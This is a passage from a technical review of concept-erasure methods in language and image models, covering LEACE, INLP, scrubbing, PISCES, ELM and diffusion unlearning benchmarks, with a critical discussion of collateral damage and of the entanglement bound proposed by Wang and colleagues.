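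The LLaMA models stayed below the baseline, so this argument doesn't apply to them, but a rough calculation helps show how large the damage was. With 18 possible tags, as in the BERT experiment below, losing only the ability to predict the next word's part of speech could raise the loss by at most log₂ 18 = 4.17 bits per token, or 1.04 bits per byte at four bytes per token. The true maximum is lower because some tags are much more common than others. LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte in LLaMA 7B and by more in the other six models, so all seven must have lost more than this ability. The additional loss isn't necessarily collateral damage, because a model may need the parts of speech of earlier words to work out who did what to whom, and therefore which noun is likely to come next.

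LEACE's figure is also not a clean measure of reliance, partly because part of speech overlaps with the identity of common words. "The" makes up a large share of English determiners, so the average determiner vector is probably close to the average vector for "the". Equalizing the averages for determiners and nouns therefore removes much of what distinguishes "the" from other words. Commas have a similar effect on the average for punctuation. Linear guardedness requires this collateral loss, because a linear probe that could identify "the" could also predict "determiner" better than chance.

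The mismatch between the edited vectors and the frozen layers causes further avoidable damage, which can build up over dozens of layers as each block's output is edited again.

Other features of the experiment could make the increase too small. The models may have kept using nonlinear traces of part of speech that LEACE leaves in place. Some linear information may also have survived because of where the edits were made. In these models, each block reads a normalized copy of a running sum and adds its output to that sum. Belrose and colleagues edited the normalized copies, so the sum itself apparently still carried part-of-speech information past the edits to the output layer.

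The errors go in both directions, so the 1.04 bits for LLaMA 7B is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the model relies on part of speech. Training the model with the edits in place would show how much of the loss disappears when the weights can adapt. Belrose and colleagues suggest such training as future work, although their aim is to build models that cannot use a given concept. They warn that training might get around the edits by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

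### Erasure at single layers of BERT

Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from BERT, one layer at a time. They used sentences from the English Universal Dependencies collection, labeled using a set of 18 part-of-speech tags, and did not mask the words BERT had to predict. After each edit, they ran the edited vectors through the remaining layers and measured the change in accuracy and loss.

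LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, near the end of the network. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. A researcher who used INLP might conclude that BERT relies on part of speech mainly in its middle layers, while one who used LEACE might conclude that it does so mainly in the last few.

The INLP result is hard to interpret because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, while the random control removed only 18. The control was therefore a suitable comparison for LEACE but not for INLP. The middle layers may simply be more sensitive to losing so many dimensions.

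Belrose and colleagues infer from the LEACE curve that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Linear probes for part of speech perform best at earlier layers, so erasing a concept does not necessarily do the most harm at the layer where the concept is easiest to read.

However, BERT may use part of speech in many layers and still lose the most performance when it is erased near the end. After an edit at layer 3, many later layers could rebuild the concept from nonlinear traces, while few or none remain after an edit at layer 11. The unmasked input could also contribute to the late drop. Because the input includes each word BERT has to predict, the last layers mainly need to convert a vector back into that word. Part of speech overlaps with word identity, so erasing it there may interfere with copying. Masking the words would test whether copying contributes to the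 drop, and scrubbing all layers up to a given depth would test whether later layers rebuild the concept.

### INLP at many layers

Belrose and colleagues developed scrubbing partly because they considered INLP too destructive to apply to multiple layers of a model. They write that this is impossible "without causing its outputs to collapse into gibberish". None of their figures or tables directly supports this claim. Their LLaMA and Pythia experiment didn't include INLP, and they show no generated text. For collateral damage they cite Kumar and colleagues, whose tests used classifiers rather than text generation.

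The claim is still plausible because INLP at a single layer sharply lowered BERT's accuracy in tests by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues. But other erasure methods can cause collapse too. SAL removes few directions per layer, yet it left all seven models worse than the token-frequency baseline. Those models would probably also produce incoherent text, as would the three Pythia models that fell below the baseline after LEACE.

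### Narrower concepts

Belrose and colleagues call for testing erasure on concepts much narrower than part of speech and measuring whether the model's behavior changes as expected. Collateral loss is easier to identify with a narrow concept, because losing the concept itself can raise the average loss only slightly. Suppose 3% of tokens are verbs whose form depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. A model that lost only this distinction, and gave the two forms equal probability, would lose at most one bit at each such verb. The average loss would rise by at most 0.03 bits per token, or less than 0.01 bits per byte. If it rose by 0.1 bits per byte instead, almost all of the increase would be collateral. An increase near zero would suggest little collateral loss, but the experimenter would still have to test the verbs separately to find out whether the erasure had worked.

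The stability measure of Guerner and colleagues comes close to such a test, and it showed no loss when they erased a single direction for verb number. Erasing grammatical gender from a French version of GPT-2 gave a stability of 0.95, meaning that 95% of the other information survived. For opinions about food, service, noise or ambiance in restaurant reviews, stability was between 0.60 and 0.84 in seven combinations of model and topic, even though the edits removed only 29% to 84% of the information about the opinion. A reviewer's opinion of the food probably correlates with much of the other language in the review, so one direction may contain parts of many features. The estimates are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 0.14.

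Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, scrubbed narrow grammatical concepts from every layer of a small model. They had trained it from scratch to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The model translated 47.0% of the test sentences exactly right. Kumon and Yanaka also found a subnetwork, by switching off some of the model's weights, that translated 91.4% correctly.

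Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries reduced the subnetwork's accuracy almost to zero. Scrubbing only the boundaries for phrases that modify indirect objects reduced accuracy less, so the subnetwork apparently had another way to translate some of these sentences. In a separate test with phrases that modify subjects, scrubbing the boundaries for direct objects improved accuracy. Kumon and Yanaka suggest the subnetwork had learned the direct-object pattern too closely.

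To check for collateral loss, they trained a linear probe to translate individual words from the encoder's final vectors, a task that doesn't require grammar. They counted a sentence as correct only if the probe translated all its content words correctly:

| Network | Before erasure | Phrase boundaries erased | Dependency labels erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole model | 90.1% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| subnetwork for indirect objects | 87.9% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
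| subnetwork for subjects | 88.0% | 81.2% | 88.2% |

The drops are small compared with the near-total loss in translation, and results varied by 2 to 6 points between training runs. But the probe tests only whether the vectors still contain information about the words, not whether the frozen decoder, the half of the model that writes the Japanese, can still use those vectors. Exact-match scoring also makes moderate damage look severe. A model that chose 80% of tokens correctly, with independent errors, would get only 11% of ten-token translations entirely right.

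The same kind of scoring weakens the evidence that the scrubbing worked. After most edits, a linear probe labeled every word correctly in 0% of the sentences. But a probe that was right about 60% of words would label a ten-word sentence perfectly only 0.6% of the time, so a score of 0% is possible even if much of the erased information remains.

Holstege and colleagues tested newer and larger models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, but edited only the last layer. They used prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". A regression then estimated how many times larger the odds of "he" became when each score rose by one unit. An ideal edit would bring the stereotype factor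 to 1 and leave the factual factor unchanged. Each cell gives the stereotype factor, then the factual factor:

| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.59, 15.71 | 3.84, 20.20 | 3.98, 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80, 5.90 | 0.84, 4.81 | 0.87, 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85, 12.14 | 0.88, 16.32 | 0.88, 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79, 24.27 | 0.81, 33.24 | 0.82, 13.43 |

All three methods removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. On a logarithmic scale, SAL also reduced the factual effect by 36% in Llama 2 7B and 57% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 9% and 31% for LEACE.

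The three methods remove the same directions, so the differences in the table come from how well the edited vectors suit the frozen output layer. This may also explain much of the gap between SAL and LEACE in the scrubbing experiment, although in that experiment the two methods also produced different inputs for every later layer.

SPLICE was designed to protect the factual information, but it still changed the factual effect, raising the factor by more than half in both Llama 2 models and lowering it in Llama 3 8B. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, so it can't simply replace LEACE in concept scrubbing.

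## Factual recall, fluency and related concepts

A linear eraser can remove an attribute that every word has, such as part of speech, from the vectors that pass through a model. Some engineers want a model to stop producing anything about a subject, such as Harry Potter or guns. They are then targeting a body of facts, without a label on each input, and they usually change the model's weights. No simple condition like linear guardedness defines success. Researchers test the edited model by asking it questions or having it draw pictures, and collateral loss appears as wrong answers, broken text or missing objects.

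### How PISCES and ELM work

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced PISCES, which edits a model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Earlier research had linked these blocks to the recall of facts. For an input x, a block outputs

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …,

where the vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are part of the weights, and the input determines the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on. One vector can contribute to several subjects, so deleting whole vectors would damage unrelated facts. PISCES removes only part of each vector:

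1. Decompose the vectors. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, expresses each one as a combination of features from a large set.
2. Find the concept's features. PISCES calculates which output words each feature makes more or less likely and selects features whose words clearly belong to the concept. A person then checks the selection.
3. Choose which vectors to edit. PISCES takes those in which a selected feature reaches a set fraction of its maximum strength.
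4. Give the feature a negative strength in those vectors and convert them back into weights. The vectors then suppress the concept instead of promoting it.

An edited vector affects the output only when an input activates it, whereas a projection changes every representation that varies along the removed direction. However, the autoencoder reconstructs vectors imperfectly, and the errors add up. Across eleven concepts, the number of selected features correlated at −0.64 with the edited model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Larger edits thus tended to do more damage, as in linear erasure, although concepts with more features may also be broader.

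In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) present ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which uses the language model itself to estimate whether a text relates to the unwanted concept. These estimates define a target distribution in which related text is less likely. Training adjusts the model to match this distribution with a low-rank update, meaning that the change to each weight matrix has few independent directions. Other parts of the training objective protect general knowledge and fluent writing.

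### Lost facts about related subjects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with ELM, RMU, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). RMU fine-tunes a model by changing its hidden representations, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite individual facts, such as who wrote a particular book. For each erased concept, the edited models answered 50 open questions about it and further questions about similar subjects. When the erased concept was Harry Potter, for example, the further questions were about *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel. Another language model graded the answers.

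The table gives each score as a percentage of the unedited model's score. "Writing" covers instruction-following and coherence on 50 short tasks. "Relearning" is accuracy on the erased concept after further training on text about it that omits the answers.

| Model and method | Erased concept | Related subjects | MMLU | Writing | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
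| Gemma, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 102.3 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
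| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |

MEMIT reduced accuracy on related subjects the most in both models. Gemma lost 62% of its original accuracy on them. ELM is the clearest example of damage concentrated on related subjects. It preserved 89% of Gemma's MMLU score and nearly all of its writing score, but only 54% of its accuracy on those subjects.

Much of this loss was avoidable, because PISCES caused far less of it than ELM and MEMIT did and erased the same concepts at least as well. Its advantage over RMU is less certain. In Llama, the two methods differ by less than one point on every measure except relearning, and the confidence intervals are several points wide for the erased concepts and related subjects.

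Relearning also raises doubts about what the other methods had erased. After erasure with ELM, relearning raised Llama's accuracy on the erased concepts from 21% of its original level to 103%, even though the training text left out the answers, so most of the facts must still have been in the weights. Some of the loss on related subjects may also be reversible, but the relearning test covered only the erased concepts.

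None of the methods in this comparison is a linear eraser such as LEACE, so the results don't show how much a projection would reduce factual recall.

### Loss of fluent text

Heavy damage can also affect how a model writes. MEMIT halved Gemma's writing score, although the effect varied widely, with a confidence interval of about 26 points in each direction.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), a preprint of the ELM paper, describes a more controlled failure, in which the researchers trained the language model Zephyr-7B with a random vector in place of ELM's target distribution. This erased some knowledge about cyberattacks but made the model's text incoherent. One sample, apparently about a family of viruses, contains the fragment "gene polynom between alpha viruses Generate". A random target contains no information about which words can sensibly follow one another,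 so a model that learns to match it also unlearns grammar. ELM's target is a modified version of the model's own predictions, which preserves most of that information.

The full version of ELM produced the sentence "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant," which is grammatical but uninformative. This may be the intended kind of answer about an erased subject, but about a related subject it would be a factual failure that a test of fluency alone could miss.

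### Related concepts in image generators

Collateral loss is easier to see in image generators. Stable Diffusion, the model used in most of these experiments, starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. After an engineer erases "cat", the model should still be able to draw a tiger.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built the EraseBench benchmark to test this. They erased a concept, asked the model for images of related concepts, and used an image classifier to check whether those concepts appeared. The related concepts included similar-looking objects, artists with similar styles, and the other half of a familiar pair, such as "moon" after erasing "sun". The table shows the share of images that the classifier recognized as the requested concept. Lower is better in the first column of numbers, which covers the erased objects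 themselves.

| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE, which computes its weight changes with a formula instead of training, preserved related concepts best but erased the least. Its models still generated the erased object in 42% of images, and in 68% when the prompt used a synonym. The other four methods lowered accuracy on similar objects by about 20 points. They damaged artists' styles even more, perhaps because styles share more features than objects do. Receler lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 36.7% on a fourth group, close relatives within a category, such as guppies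 after "goldfish" was erased.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found damage across a broader range of prompts. The study combined 79 everyday objects with optional sizes, colors and materials to produce 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", and generated four images for each. The six methods tested lowered accuracy on the erased concepts from about 93% to between 23% and 34%. Accuracy on all the other concepts also fell, from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, with larger drops for concepts closer to the target.

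Erasing a concept can cause attribute leakage, in which a property of the erased object appears on something else. For example, erasing "couch" can make a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produce a blue plant. Every method increased leakage, with reported figures between 17% and 26%.

An average loss of 25 to 39 points on everything outside the target is hard to reconcile with other tests of the same methods. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026), UCE preserved 99% of the original accuracy on unrelated concepts and ESD preserved 97%. The prompts may explain part of the difference. In the study by Saha and colleagues, a quarter of the prompts for each object include the word "red", so erasing "red car" could affect many prompts unrelated to cars. Unusual combinations such as a wooden car may also be easier to disrupt than ordinary objects.

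### The effect of the replacement

Many erasure methods train the edited model to treat a prompt for the unwanted concept as a different prompt, often an empty one. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that the choice of replacement affects how much the edit damages other concepts. They took 25 concepts from five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment), erased them one at a time, and generated 500 images of every concept after each edit.

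With the empty prompt as the replacement, erasing "English springer" strongly affected other dog breeds but hardly affected most other concepts. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Whichever concept the researchers erased, the model got worse at drawing "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells), both of which the original model drew correctly only about 60% of the time.

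Bui and colleagues then tried seven replacements for each erased concept. A synonym did the least damage but barely erased the concept. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A close relative that was not a synonym preserved other concepts best, such as replacing "English springer" with another breed, "Clumber spaniel".

A simple linear model accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose a layer multiplies a prompt's vector by a weight matrix W. The engineer wants the erased concept e to produce the output that the replacement t produced before. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

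W′ = W + W(t − e)eᵀ / ‖e‖².

For any other concept r, the output then changes by

W′r − Wr = [(r · e) / ‖e‖²] · W(t − e).

The fraction measures how similar r is to the erased concept, which explains why the damage is local. The second factor is the difference between the outputs for the replacement and the erased concept. Suppose the similarity to "English springer" is 0.8 for another breed and 0.05 for "church". If the output for "Clumber spaniel" is 2 units away from the original and the output for the empty prompt is 10 units away, the changes are:

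| Replacement | Change for another breed | Change for "church" |
|---|---|---|
| Clumber spaniel | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| empty prompt | 8 | 0.5 |

For a synonym, the second factor is almost zero, so the edit neither erases nor damages much. The oboe result also fits this account, because a small change is more likely to ruin an image that the generator could barely produce. Real methods change many layers and often include terms that protect other concepts, so this simplified account explains the pattern but can't predict exact losses.

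Some of the damage in EraseBench may therefore have been avoidable, since Amara and colleagues used the empty prompt for every method that needed a replacement. Bui and colleagues propose a method that automatically searches for a better replacement, and report that it preserves other concepts better than earlier methods. A closely related replacement isn't always acceptable, though. Replacing "pistol" with "rifle" would preserve other concepts, but the model would still draw guns.

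### The entanglement bound

Wang and colleagues argue that overlap between concepts makes some damage unavoidable. The limits on information described earlier depend on correlations between labels, but this one depends on how a particular model represents concepts internally:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

The symbols refer to activations. Each is the average vector that a prompt produces, partway through image generation, in one layer that combines the text with the developing image.

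- κ, the entanglement coefficient, measures overlap. Take all activations for prompts that produce the target, together with everything within a distance ρ of them. κ is the share of this region's volume that also lies within ρ of another concept's activations.
- ε is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ is the average distance that the edit moves activations for prompts about other concepts.
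- L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of distance between activations.

Suppose a prompt always produces a horse before the edit. A successful edit must lower the probability of a horse from 1 to at most ε. If that probability changes by at most L per unit of movement in the activation, the edit must move the activation by at least (1 − ε)/L. If it moves the activations for a share κ of the prompts for other concepts equally far, the average movement across all prompts for other concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L. With κ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.174, the value that Wang and colleagues estimated from pairs of prompts, this minimum average is 4.4 units.

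Wang and colleagues state the theorem under two assumptions, that the probability of drawing a concept changes smoothly with the activation and that erasure moves every target activation by some minimum distance. In the proof, they also assume that at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts falls in the overlap, and that the minimum movement applies to everything within ρ of the target's activations.

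Wang and colleagues tested the smoothness assumption on hundreds of prompt pairs and found no violation. However, they ran the test only on the unedited model, while the proof compares the edited model with the original. They supported the minimum-movement assumption by measuring how far six methods moved activations when erasing "horse".

The assumption that κ equals the share of other concepts' prompts whose activations fall in the target's region is unrealistic. κ is the share of that region that other concepts cover. For "dog", κ is 0.89, so 89% of the prompts for all other concepts would have to produce activations in the dog region. The experiments use 64 other concepts, including teapots and volcanoes, and only five count as neighbors of "dog". If overlap with the rest is negligible, as Wang and colleagues argue, the true share is at most 8%.

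A deeper problem is that the proof extends the minimum movement to everything within ρ by assuming that nearby activations must move together. Compare a prompt that always produces a horse with one that always produces a donkey and never a horse. The probability of a horse differs by 1 between them, so by the smoothness assumption their activations are at least 1/L apart. Without the assumption that nearby activations move together, an edit could move the horse activation by the required distance, which is at most 1/L, and leave the donkey activation where it was. Of the prompts that produce donkeys, only those that also produce horses would have to change.

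Even if the bound held, the theorem would not prove that every robust eraser must spoil images of related concepts, because γ measures movement inside the network rather than errors in images. L limits how much a given movement can change an image but sets no minimum, so a large movement could have no visible effect.

### How thirteen methods compare with the bound

The experiments still show whether current methods face such a trade-off. Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to erase "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle". The table gives the average share of prompts naming the target that no longer produced it, and the accuracy on neighboring concepts as a percentage of the original accuracy. SAeUron's average excludes "castle".

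| Method | Target erased | Neighbors preserved |
|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| EDiff | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 59.0% |

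No method erased more than 90% of the target while preserving more than 80% of its neighbors, which is consistent with a trade-off. But methods that erased the target equally well damaged its neighbors to very different degrees. CPE erased the target as fully as STEREO and preserved four times as much of its neighbors, so most of STEREO's damage on this measure was unnecessary.

The bound concerns how far activations move, which Wang and colleagues measured across all five targets for only five of the thirteen methods. With each of these five methods, neighbors tended to move farther when κ was higher, although the relationship was very weak for SalUn. For STEREO, Wang and colleagues also calculated the value of L that would make the bound exact for each target. The values ranged only from 0.0032 to 0.0035, and they took this consistency as a sign that STEREO operates near the bound.

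That agreement depends on their taking κ from a middle layer and the movement from a later one, whereas the theorem refers to a single layer. Their estimates of κ for the later layer give values of L from about 0.0015 to 0.0050, a more than threefold range.

AdvUnlearn's results also suggest that STEREO is not near the bound. Wang and colleagues tested both methods with indirect prompts, which describe a concept's usual surroundings without naming it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse. Erasing "cat" with STEREO moved the neighbors' activations by 234 units, and the model still produced cats for 7% of the indirect prompts. Erasing it with AdvUnlearn moved them by only 111 units, and the model produced no cats for those prompts.

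STEREO's damage to images did increase steadily with κ across the original five targets. However, many of the neighbors are examples of the target itself:

| Target | κ | Neighbors preserved by STEREO | Neighbors that are kinds of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 0 of 6 |
| cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 1 of 5 (kitten) |
| horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 4 of 7 (pony, mare, stallion, foal) |
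| bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 4 of 5 (grizzly, panda, polar bear, cub) |
| dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 5 of 5 (puppy and four breeds) |

Losing nearly all the neighbors of "dog", such as "Labrador", is a requirement of successful erasure rather than collateral loss, because the definition of ε covers every possible prompt and a Labrador is a dog. The order of the targets fits this explanation as well as it fits κ.

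Five additional targets don't separate the two explanations. Every neighbor of "snake" is a kind of snake, and the same pattern holds for "fish", "tree" and "car". Across these targets and "butterfly", average preservation by four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

Researchers score the same behavior in opposite ways. EraseBench treats "kitten" as a synonym that should disappear with "cat", while Wang and colleagues count it as a neighbor to preserve. Saha and colleagues consider it a failure if a model still draws cars after "vehicle" is erased, and they found that models could still draw subclasses in more than 80% of cases across six categories. By contrast, Wang and colleagues list ESD's edit for "snake" as one of three clean erasures, partly because the model could still draw cobras and pythons. An engineer therefore has to decide which examples belong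 to a concept before measuring collateral loss.

Some of the damage is collateral under any definition. After STEREO erased "horse", images of donkeys and zebras became visibly worse. These animals are distinct from horses but closely associated with them, as lipstick is with gender in the face photographs.

### Why general benchmarks can look unharmed

A score averaged over many subjects, like a loss averaged over a long text, barely changes when the damage is local. Image researchers often test edited models on captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Text Prompts* that most COCO concepts are only weakly related to the erased one, and they propose a separate score for concepts with a similar shape or context, such as cameras when "gun" is erased.

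The format of a test also affects how much a language model appears to lose. MMLU has four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%. If Gemma originally answered 57% of the questions correctly, guessing alone would preserve 44% of its score. Keeping 56.9% of its score after MEMIT would then mean keeping less than a quarter of its original advantage over guessing. Multiple-choice questions also require a model only to recognize the right answer, while the questions about related subjects required it to produce one. This difference may explain part of the gap between ELM's scores on MMLU and on related subjects. Open questions about unrelated subjects would separate the effect of format from the effect of a subject's distance from the erased concept.

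The image experiments of Wang and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the same classifier for neighbors and unrelated concepts. Twelve of the thirteen methods preserved more than 85% of the original accuracy on unrelated concepts such as cactuses and jellyfish, but only two of them preserved that much on neighbors. In FLUX, a newer image generator, ESD preserved 95% to 99% on unrelated concepts but only 36% to 41% on neighbors.
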